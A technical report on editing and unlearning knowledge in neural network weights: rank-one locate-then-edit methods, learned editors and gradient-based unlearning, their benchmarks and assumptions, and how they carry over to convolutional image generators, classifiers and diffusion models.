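# Editing and Unlearning Knowledge in the Weights of Neural Networks Other Than Transformers

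## What weight editing and unlearning change, and what they assume

Weight editing and unlearning change what a trained neural network knows without training it again from the start. Weight editing adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to change one chosen fact or rule while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. After a successful edit, a language model might place the Space Needle in Paris but still place every other Seattle landmark in Seattle. Unlearning changes a network so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen data or knowledge. People want edits mainly because facts go out of date or were wrong to begin with. The reasons for unlearning are more varied. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions private data that a model can recite, copyrighted novels, help with biological weapons, and European and Californian laws that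 let people demand deletion.

Weight editing and unlearning change a network's weights. Retrieval (looking up documents and giving them to the model with the question), prompting (putting instructions or corrections in the input) and activation steering (adding a vector to the network's internal signals while it runs) leave the weights unchanged, so the old answer returns once the document, prompt or vector is removed. Some methods called editing, such as GRACE and WISE, also keep the original weights and store corrections in extra modules. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods extension-based. They are outside the subject of this report because a correction stored beside a network is poor evidence about how the network's own weights hold knowledge.

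Researchers refined most of the methods below on transformers, the design behind most large language models, and the methods rely on many assumptions about that design.

### Layers, keys and values

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. This running vector is the residual stream: every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. For a single token,

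$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $h^l$ is the vector after layer $l$. The term $a^l$ comes from attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens. The term $m^l$ comes from a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. The MLP normalises the vector, multiplies it by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the output projection $W$.

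The key $k$ is the vector that reaches $W$, and the value $v$ is the vector that $W$ returns. They are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. If the key encodes "Space Needle" and the value pushes later layers towards "Seattle", then $W$ works rather like a lookup table, and an editor could rewrite one entry. Geva and colleagues proposed this kind of interpretation in 2021, and most weight editing relies on it.

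A recurrent layer compresses the tokens so far into a state of fixed size instead of using attention. In the simplest case, it updates the state by a rule such as $s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t$, where $x_t$ is the current token's vector. An output projection then usually adds what the layer reads from the state to a residual stream. State-space models such as Mamba use layers of this kind. The network rebuilds the state for each new input, but the matrices $A$ and $B$ are weights and persist, so a lasting edit has to change weights such as these rather than the state.

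### The rank-one edit

Suppose an edit must make $W$ map the key $k$ to a new value $v$. Infinitely many changes $D$ satisfy $(W + D)k = v$, and the sensible choice is the one that changes the outputs for other keys least. Let $C$ be the key covariance, the average of $k'k'^{T}$ over the keys $k'$ that occur in ordinary text. The average squared change in the output over those keys is $\mathrm{tr}(D C D^{T})$, so the edit should minimise this subject to $(W + D)k = v$.

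Give the constraint a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero (and absorbing a factor of two into $\lambda$) gives $DC = \lambda k^{T}$. Since $C$ is symmetric and, one assumes, invertible, $D = \lambda (C^{-1}k)^{T}$. The constraint then fixes $\lambda$, because $\lambda\,(k^{T}C^{-1}k)$ must equal $v - Wk$. Hence

$$D = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}.$$

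This is rank-one because it is an outer product of two vectors. The first vector, $v - Wk$, is the difference between the new value and the old matrix's output for $k$. The second determines how much of that difference is added to the output for each input. Multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves $D$ unchanged, so only the relative use of different directions matters.

A small example shows the role of $C$. Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, $k = (1, 1)$ and $v = (3, 1)$. The old output is $(1, 1)$, so the edit must add $(2, 0)$. Since $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^{T}C^{-1}k = 1.25$, the change $D$ has first row $(0.4, 1.6)$ and second row zero, which gives $(W + D)k = (3, 1)$. If $C$ were the identity, the first row would be $(1, 1)$, and the edit would still succeed. But ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily, and the covariance makes the change smaller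 in that direction and larger in the second. This reduces the average squared disturbance, $\mathrm{tr}(D C D^{T})$, from 5 to 3.2. However, the output for a unit input along the rarer second direction shifts by 1.6 instead of 1.

### Locate-then-edit: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The formula does not specify which matrix to edit or how to obtain $k$ and $v$. Locate-then-edit methods determine both, then compute the change in closed form. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the first of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They took the rank-one edit from earlier work on image generators.

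Causal tracing looks for the internal vectors a model relies on to recall a fact. The model runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times: once normally, once with noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and once with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its clean value. If restoring that vector brings the answer back, it carries much of the information the model needs. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs in runs of ten layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs in the same way recovered only up to 1.6.

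ROME therefore edits the output projection of one middle-layer MLP. The key is the input to that projection at the subject's last token, averaged over random text placed before the subject. The value is an MLP output that makes the model predict the new object. ROME searches for it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". $C$ is estimated from Wikipedia text.

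To test ROME, the same group built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records, each containing a false statement that the edit should make the model's answer. Its three main measures are now standard. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edit's own prompt. Generalization is the same share on rewordings of that prompt. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar, unedited subjects on which the true object is still more probable than the new one. On GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 records, ROME scored 100.0 per cent on efficacy, 96.4 on generalization and 75.4 on specificity, compared with a specificity of 78.1 before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning matched ROME on efficacy but fell to 40.4 on specificity. On the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 2,000 records), ROME's scores in the same order were 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9.

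This was good evidence that a fact can be written into a middle MLP, at least in GPT models, though Meng and colleagues reported exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". Edits also work in only one direction, so teaching the model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. Human raters found text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the new fact than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

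ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for batches, stacks many keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the corresponding missing parts into $R$, and solves one least-squares problem over old and new pairs together:

$$D = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the key covariance times a weight that sets how strongly to protect old associations. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J), which it can do because the residual stream is a sum, so each layer can contribute a share. It edits the layers in ascending order and recomputes the keys after each one, since an earlier edit alters the inputs to later layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J on zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, MEMIT had an efficacy of 96.7 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent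 for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row.

MEMIT balances the new fact against the old ones instead of enforcing $(W + D)k = v$ exactly. In *MetaKE*, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) calculate that, in a local approximation, a single edit achieves only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the planned change, with $\rho = k^{T}C_0^{-1}k$ when there are no earlier edits. In the toy example, with $C_0 = C$, $\rho$ is 1.25 and the first output rises to about 2.1 instead of 3. The fraction varies from request to request. Liu and colleagues measured $\rho$ for 500 edits and found that the 95th percentile was about 49 times the 5th on zsRE and four to five times the 5th on CounterFact.

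AlphaEdit takes a stricter line on protection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, multiply the change by a matrix $P$ that projects onto the null space of the preserved keys, the directions that those keys don't use at all. If $K_0$ holds the preserved keys then $DPK_0 = 0$, and the outputs for them can't move. Let $K_p$ hold the keys of earlier edits, and write $S = K_1 K_1^{T} + K_p K_p^{T}$ for the new and earlier keys together. The solution is then

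$$D = R K_1^{T} P\,(I + S P)^{-1}.$$

Real covariances have few eigenvalues of exactly zero, so AlphaEdit counts every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. It needs a layer wide enough to have directions the sampled keys barely use. The toy matrix above has none, so AlphaEdit could not edit it. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, Fang and colleagues report 98.9 per cent efficacy on CounterFact, against 65.7 for MEMIT. Specificity still dropped from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, up to the cut-off, and not everything the model knows.

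These methods have struggled most with sequential editing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an early account of the problem, describes applying ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact after another. Both methods gradually damaged neighbouring facts, but ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT.

The scores themselves also need some care. CounterFact only asks whether the new object beats the old one. zsRE asks whether the new answer is the model's top prediction, and tests specificity on randomly drawn facts, which rarely lie near enough to the edit to suffer from it. Many tests also use teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it predicts the next. When Yang and colleagues let edited models generate answers freely, six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 38.5 per cent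 success where the literature reported about 96, and after 1,000 sequential edits average success was around 10 per cent. Comparisons between architectures are therefore safest when both sides took the same test. (Some papers add fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, and portability, meaning whether the model can reason one step from the new fact.)

### Learned editors, fine-tuning and adapters

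*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, an auxiliary network that learns to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a better edit. For a single token, the gradient for a linear layer is the outer product of the layer's input $u$ and the error signal $\delta$ at its output. The auxiliary network takes in $u$ and $\delta$ and outputs a new pair, so it handles $2d$ numbers instead of the $d^2$ in the full gradient. Its training rewards the right answer on reworded prompts and penalises any change in the model's output on unrelated ones. MEND doesn't require a theory of where facts are stored, but it does need example edits and a training run for each model. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that it deteriorates as edits accumulate and the weights drift from those it was trained on.

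A simple alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the network on the new fact. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, as the specificity figure above suggests. A low-rank adapter constrains fine-tuning by freezing $W$ and training only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, which can be added to $W$ afterwards. Adapters can also be used for unlearning, but they don't fix a bad training objective. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports a significant drop in general ability when low-rank adapters were trained with gradient ascent, and a much smaller drop when a hinge-type loss was used instead.

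### Methods for unlearning

In editing, the desired answer is known in advance, but in unlearning the target is a model that doesn't yet exist. It is the model that would have resulted from training only on the retain set (the data on which performance must be preserved), without the forget set (the data whose influence must be removed). Exact unlearning produces this model, and all other methods approximate it. One exact method is to retrain from scratch, which usually takes too much compute for a large model. Another is replay, which returns to a checkpoint from before the forget data first appeared and reruns the recorded training steps without that data.

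Task-vector negation is perhaps the simplest method. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, subtracts the original weights from the copy's to get a "task vector", and then subtracts a suitably scaled version of that vector from the original weights. The hope is that moving the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning will have the opposite effect.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the prediction loss instead of lowering it. The trouble is that the loss has no upper limit. Even when the model has already lost an answer, the gradient keeps pushing at full strength, and Zhang and colleagues saw general ability fall quickly to zero and the output turn to gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

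$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the current probability of the unwanted answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model and the average runs over the forget set. Writing $q$ for the ratio of the two, the gradient is that of gradient ascent times $2q^{\beta}/(1+q^{\beta})$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer disappears; with $\beta = 1$ it is about 0.02 once the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value. As $\beta$ goes to zero the method becomes gradient ascent again. In practice people usually add an ordinary training loss on the retain set to either method.

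Li and colleagues proposed representation misdirection (RMU) in 2024. Its loss pushes the activations of one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction on forget-set text and keeps them near their original values on other text. When the input is forget-set text, on virology for example, later layers then receive something close to noise. Unlike steering, RMU changes the weights during training, and those changes remain afterwards.

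### Benchmarks for unlearning

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem of the missing target model by using invented data. The language model GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model is fine-tuned on all of them and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model fine-tuned only on the others has never seen the forgotten ones and can serve as the target.

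The benchmark's two main measures are model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines answer probability, word overlap with the right answer and a "truth ratio" on questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts. For each question, the truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, adjusting for length. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) explains that forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forgotten authors with the reference model's. A high p-value is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), describes the comparison as one with the original model, in which case a high p-value would be bad. On a small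 sample, failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that the models match, and the easiest level has only 40 questions.

RWKU and WMDP test the unlearning of knowledge acquired in pretraining. In RWKU, the targets are real, well-known people. It supplies no forget set and tests for remaining knowledge with completions, questions and adversarial prompts. WMDP, introduced in the same paper as RMU, uses four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Unlearning succeeds on WMDP if accuracy is near the 25 per cent expected from guessing and scores on general tests hold up. Neither benchmark includes a retrained reference model, so both measure only whether the knowledge still appears in a model's answers, which is less than TOFU is meant to establish.

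### Six assumptions

Behind the closed-form edits stand six assumptions about the network.

1. A block adds its output linearly to the residual stream. A desired change in the stream is then simply a desired change in the value. If the network rescales or gates the output first, the editor has to aim for something else.
2. Some matrix acts as a key-value store, with keys distinct enough for an edit to pick out one subject.
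3. The network reads the fact at a predictable layer and position, such as a middle layer at the subject's last token.
4. The network uses the matrix once per forward pass, in the sense that a token's vector doesn't come back through it. If the toy network above fed its output through the edited matrix a second time, the first entry would come out at 5.8 instead of 3.
5. The measured key statistics match those met in use. Suppose the true covariance in the toy example were $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, the reverse of the measured one. The average squared disturbance would be 10.4, about twice that of an edit with no covariance at all.
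6. The path through the network stays the same after the change. This could fail where a router decides which weights to use and an edit alters its decision.

The families lean on these to very different degrees.

| Family | Needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | 1 to 6 | They compute the change in advance from a key, a value and key statistics |
| MEND | 5, loosely | New edits must resemble the training edits, and the weights must stay close to the original ones |
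| Fine-tuning, adapters, gradient ascent, NPO | 6 | The gradient accounts for reuse and gating, but only along the current path |
| Task-vector negation | 6 | It also assumes that weight changes roughly add and subtract |
| RMU | 3 (the layer only) and 6 | The knowledge has to pass through the chosen layer |
| Retraining, replay | None | They train the desired model directly |

Gradient methods make few assumptions and run on nearly any differentiable network, so their success on a recurrent model is weak evidence of where that model stores its facts. A successful rank-one edit is stronger evidence, but it shows only that changing a matrix can override a fact, which is possible even if the network originally stored the fact elsewhere.

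## Convolutional image models

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derived the rank-one edit for image generators two years before Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2. These generators consist mostly of convolutions and have no tokens or attention. The aim was to change a rule inside the generator, so that one edit would alter every image it made from then on. In a model of church exteriors, for example, a single edit replaced domes with pointed spires.

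### A convolution as a memory

A convolutional layer works on a grid of feature vectors, one for each location in the image. It is usually described as sliding a small block of weights, called the kernel, over the grid and combining each 3×3 neighbourhood into one output vector. Bau and colleagues describe the same computation as mapping the feature vector at each location (the key) to the 3×3 patch of output it contributes around that location (the value). In a layer that goes from 512 channels to 256, the kernel is a 256×512×3×3 array, which can be reshaped into a matrix with 2,304 rows (256 × 9) and 512 columns. The matrix maps a key of 512 numbers to a value of 2,304 numbers, and the layer's output is the sum of the overlapping patches.

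This reading is only useful if a location's features mean much the same thing without their neighbours. To test this, Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of features in isolation and compared them with patches of the same size cropped from complete images. The two were most alike in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2, a generator with 30 million parameters, and from layer 4 onwards in the older Progressive GAN. They recommend editing these layers. The comparison is a fairly direct test of assumption 2, that the matrix acts as a key-value store, and the result depended on the layer.

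For a purely linear layer, the solution is the rank-one formula given earlier. But a real layer also includes a bias, normalisation and a nonlinear function, and StyleGANv2 rescales the channels for each image. Bau and colleagues therefore kept the part of the formula that depends on the key, the direction $d = C^{-1}k_*$, and searched for the other part numerically:

$$\Lambda = \arg\min_{\Lambda} \lVert v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^{T}) \rVert.$$

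Here $f$ is the whole layer, including its nonlinear parts. In practice, the method ran gradient descent on all the layer's weights and projected the change back onto the permitted direction every ten steps. Because a pasted object covers many locations, it has many keys, and the update can use several directions. Turning domes into trees took a rank-one change, and turning them into spires took a rank-ten change.

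The user sets these vectors indirectly, by editing images. They copy an object from one generated image and paste it into another, which determines the value and the key, and then mark similar places in a few more images, which determines the direction. After a user pasted a hat onto one horse and marked the heads of four others, the generator put hats on horses of many shapes and poses, although its training images contained no horses wearing hats.

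Bau and colleagues used 10,000 images to compare restrictions on the dome-to-spire edit. LPIPS measures perceptual difference, so a low score means the rest of the picture changed little.

| Weights free to change | Dome pixels correctly changed (%) | Change outside the domes (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen directions only | 92.0 | 0.02 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7 | 0.29 |
| All layers | 41.2 | 0.36 |

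The restriction sometimes weakened the edit. When the goal was to add smiles, restricted directions raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4 to 84.4 per cent, while unrestricted directions raised it to 90.9 per cent. But the unrestricted version again changed far more of the picture (0.30 against 0.04).

The method could also remove watermarks, which the church generator had learned from stock photographs. In 1,000 generated images, 64 visible watermarks appeared in the middle and 26 at the bottom. A rank-one change removed all of them, whereas switching off the 60 units most correlated with the text still left four. In a kitchen generator, another rank-one change reversed a rule about light, so that adding a window made the reflections on a distant table dimmer instead of brighter.

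### Changing a classifier's rule with one example

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2021) adapted the method to image classifiers. The edit needs an original image, such as a police van on a road, and a copy in which snow covers the road. The key is the copy's features just before the edited layer, and the value is the original's features just after it. After the edit, the layer produces roughly the same output for a snowy road as it did for a bare road, so the later layers can process the snowy road as they would a bare one. The procedure does not use the class label "police van".

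The test used real photographs of seven classes, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters, in snow, with about 20 photographs per class (nine for traffic lights). Editing with one synthetic pair reduced the errors of VGG16, a standard convolutional classifier, across several classes. Fine-tuning on the same pair didn't help, whether it trained only the edited layer or the later layers as well. The edit could harm classes for which snow is informative, such as skis. On the 246 ordinary test images containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, a difference of three images.

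Another test used CLIP, a model that matches images to text and misclassifies a teapot as an iPod when the teapot has a label reading "iPod" on it. An edit that mapped the written word to a blank patch corrected every such error on six kinds of household object. Fine-tuning the same layer and all later layers instead corrected most of the errors, but the model then associated the word with teapots, the class of the training example, and became worse at recognising actual iPods.

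These test sets are small, so the group built a larger one automatically. A segmentation model found a concept in existing images, such as wheels, and a style-transfer model gave it a new appearance, such as wood. Each edit used a few pairs of original and altered images from one class, and was scored by the share of errors caused by the alteration that it corrected. Both editing and fine-tuning did well on the class that supplied the pairs. On other classes, editing with three pairs often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it corrected. These results only include settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 per cent.

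There are two reasons to be careful when comparing editing with fine-tuning. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and learning rate with a validation set that included other classes, so the edit needs one to three examples, but choosing these settings needed many more. Fine-tuning also aimed at a class label while editing aimed at internal features, so the gap between them might be due to the targets rather than the restricted update. However, the first two rows of Bau and colleagues' table share the same feature targets, and the restriction still makes a large difference.

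The method needed one adaptation for ResNets, convolutional classifiers in which a skip connection adds each block's input to the block's output. This is the additive structure of assumption 1. If an edit inside the block replaces "snow" with "road", the skip connection still delivers the old snow features and can weaken or cancel the change. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last convolution in a block and counted the skip connection as part of that layer's output. ROME avoids this problem because its search for the value accounts for the added input.

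### One kernel for the whole image

A convolution applies the same kernel at every location. If the edit is $D = \Lambda d^{T}$ and the feature vector at location $p$ is $k_p$, then the linear part of the layer changes by

$$D k_p = \Lambda\,(d^{T}k_p)$$

around $p$, wherever $p$ happens to be. So an edit made with one wheel in one corner also acts on other wheels, and the editor doesn't need to predict where in the image the object will appear. This relaxes the positional half of assumption 3. The price is that one can't confine the edit to a place. Only the key can separate one object from another, and any surface whose features overlap with $d$ will change too.

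Transformers also share weights, since an MLP layer applies the same matrix to every token. But according to ROME, a fact in a language model has one decisive token, whereas an object in an image covers many locations, each with a slightly different key. The convolution kernel also writes into neighbouring locations. Because the key covariance averages over locations as well as images, large surfaces such as sky or grass contribute much more to it than small objects do.

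Keys can still reflect context, because each layer widens the area of the image that a feature depends on. The kitchen edit relied on this. The features on the table must already have differed depending on whether there was a window, because otherwise a change in one direction couldn't have reversed the rule.

### Erasing concepts from text-to-image models

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the network that does this is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image's features and expands them again. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so every weight acts on the same picture again and again. That breaks assumption 4, and an edit to a convolution in the U-Net could compound over the steps. (Language models that generate by unmasking also make repeated passes.)

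Editing the U-Net's cross-attention layers avoids the problem. The prompt enters the U-Net through these layers, where the network uses image features to look up information in the text. For a text embedding $c$, each layer computes an attention key $W_k c$ and an attention value $W_v c$. A separate text encoder produces $c$, so $W_k$ and $W_v$ receive the same input at every step. In this report's terms, $c$ is the key for both matrices. According to *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 such layers and therefore 32 matrices to edit.

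Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit all of these matrices in closed form. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to change and a set $P$ to preserve. To erase an artist's style, it makes the artist's name produce the output that the word "art" used to produce, so the target is simply $v_i^* = W c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of "art". Unlike ROME, UCE needs no search for the value. The method minimises the squared error on both sets together, and the resulting change is

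$$D = \left[\sum_{i \in E} (v_i^* - W c_i)\,c_i^{T}\right]\left[\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\right]^{-1}.$$

This method uses MEMIT's formula but replaces the covariance of ordinary text with a list of named concepts. An edit takes less than a minute. Image quality held up when Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once but collapsed at 500, with the Fréchet distance from real images (lower is better) rising from about 15 to 72.

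Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses gradients instead. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, fine-tune the model with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher, and need no images beyond those the model generates. Let $\epsilon^*(x,c)$ be the noise that the frozen copy predicts in a half-finished image $x$ when the prompt is $c$, and $\epsilon^*(x)$ its prediction without a prompt. The difference between them is the concept's contribution, and training pushes the new model the opposite way:

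$$\epsilon_\theta(x,c) \leftarrow \epsilon^*(x) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x,c) - \epsilon^*(x)].$$

A larger $\eta$ erases more of the concept but also does more damage. When the concept was nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83 per cent of detections and reduced classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7 per cent, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92 per cent and reduced accuracy by 34 per cent.

The effect of an edit also depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other styles almost untouched. ESD-u trains all the other layers, and it also removes features of his style from images in other artists' styles. This suggests that the link between a name and a style is stored in different weights from the ability to draw that style. UCE, like ESD-x, edits only the link between the name and the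 style.

In a test on ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 78.2 per cent of images before editing, 2.6 per cent after UCE and 12.6 per cent after ESD-u. Accuracy on the other nine classes, also 78.2 per cent before editing, was 79.8 per cent after UCE and 63.2 after ESD-u. UCE, the closed-form edit, did clearly better on both measures, but the prompts named the object, which suits a method that breaks the link to the name. On prompts that often produce nudity without asking for it, Gandikota and colleagues found that UCE reduced nudity by 49 per cent and ESD-u by 64. The earlier ESD paper reports an 83 per cent reduction for ESD-u on the same prompts (from 796 detections to 134), so differences of this size between papers are weak evidence.

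Most concepts have no identifiable forget set and no retrained model to compare with. The closest comparison is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers retrained on data filtered to remove explicit images. It still produced 417 detections on those prompts, so a model retrained on imperfectly filtered data is a poor reference for how a model without the concept would behave.

More recent closed-form methods for U-Nets edit the same weights but differ in the data they use to compute the edit or in how much they change. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) computes its edit from cross-attention outputs during denoising, rather than from text embeddings alone, to catch variations in wording. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a UCE-style update until the edited matrices are sparse.

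### From U-Nets to diffusion transformers

Newer image models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have replaced the U-Net with a transformer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that a U-Net passes information only from text to image, while these models put text tokens and image patches into a single sequence in which each can attend to the other. So they have no separate cross-attention matrices to edit. The text vectors also pick up information about the unfinished image, so they no longer provide the fixed input that made UCE simple.

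Sources disagree about whether UCE carries over to models like Flux. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) calls it architecture-agnostic, while *Z-Erase* (2026) lists it among the methods that need a redesign. Both descriptions are fair, because the formula works for any linear layer but someone has to find a suitable one. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) applies UCE and its own method to Flux's embedding layers, and reports that both erase objects effectively. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) also edits the embedding layers, and reports strong erasure of objects, styles and celebrities. These layers are a sensible choice because the text has not yet mixed with the image there and the key is fixed again.

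Further inside Flux, attention values seem to matter more than attention keys. When *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) swapped the values between "cat" and "dog", the animal in the picture changed, but swapping the keys had little effect.

ESD faced a different obstacle. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, which means that they predict a velocity (the direction from the clean image towards the noise) instead of the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with this, and *Double Projections* left ESD out of its Flux experiments for the same reason. That seems too strong. In flow matching, the half-finished image is $x = (1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\sigma$ the noise level, and the velocity is $v = \epsilon - x_0$. It follows that $\epsilon = x + (1-\sigma)v$. Substituting this into the ESD target makes the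 terms in $x$ cancel and leaves

$$v_\theta(x,c) \leftarrow v^*(x) - \eta\,[v^*(x,c) - v^*(x)],$$

which is the same rule with velocities in place of noise. Only the weighting of different noise levels in the loss changes. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline with an ESD loss of exactly this kind, together with a penalty on attention to the erased concept's tokens.

A valid loss can still give poor results. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, argue that ESD and UCE generalise poorly to Flux. They train low-rank adapters with an ESD-like loss, add an attention penalty, and project the erasing gradient so that it can only slightly worsen performance on other concepts. They also had to change how they choose the concepts to preserve. Stable Diffusion's text encoder places related words close together, but Flux relies on T5, which encodes whole sentences and gives little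 indication of which words are related. They therefore use a language model to pick the unrelated concepts. They report better erasure and image quality than earlier methods, though so far only in their own evaluation.

The hardest case is a model that processes text and image with the same matrices throughout. *FreeFlux* (2025) counts 57 blocks in Flux, of which the first 19 have separate projection matrices for text and image tokens and the other 38 share them. Z-Image, a single-stream model, has no blocks with separate matrices. When *Z-Erase* applied ESD or the original EraseAnything directly to single-stream models, image generation consistently collapsed, because changes that suppressed the word also disturbed the image tokens. This resembles the problem with a shared kernel, but the edit spills over from text to image rather than from one location to another. *Z-Erase* addresses this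 by separating the edit's effects on the two kinds of token.

How often an erased concept returns depends heavily on the test. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan et al., 2025) found that adversarial prompts developed for Stable Diffusion rarely brought concepts back in Flux, but a little further fine-tuning restored them across categories from artistic styles to celebrities. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also restored erased concepts by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new concept, so the fairest control would be a model that had never learned the concept and was given the same fine-tuning. If the erased model regained the concept much faster than the control learned it, the concept was probably still in the erased model's weights.

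## Why the same edit fails on some newer transformers

A locate-then-edit method that works almost perfectly on one newer language model can fail on another of about the same size, even though these models seem easier to edit than image transformers. Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma all stack attention and MLP blocks along a residual stream, as GPT-2 does, and every MLP ends in an output projection that the method can change.

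### AlphaEdit on five newer models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the published AlphaEdit code on the three models that Fang and colleagues used (LLaMA3-8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J) and then on five newer ones. In separate runs, each model received 2,000 facts from CounterFact and 2,000 from zsRE, in batches of 100. On the original models, efficacy, generalization and specificity were within about two percentage points of the published figures. Scores on the newer models varied far more. The table gives scores before and after editing, in per cent.

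| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 84.01 → 79.97 | 40.93 → 96.81 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 87.14 → 66.46 | 32.66 → 92.88 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 85.12 → 59.97 | 29.85 → 88.04 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 54.46 → 49.70 | 2.15 → 0.00 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 86.08 → 55.24 | 10.85 → 0.43 |

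Qwen2.5-3B matched the original models on CounterFact efficacy and lost only four points of specificity, fewer than any of them, although its generalization was lower (89 per cent, against 93 to 96). Gemma-2 scored 45 per cent on efficacy, 48 on generalization and 55 on specificity. CounterFact only compares two objects, so a model that has lost both facts should score about 50 per cent on all three measures, and the efficacy score is not evidence that nearly half the edits worked. On zsRE, where the model has to predict the answer itself, Gemma-2's score on unrelated facts also fell from 12.4 to 0.5 per cent, so the edits seem to have destroyed much of the knowledge stored in the model.

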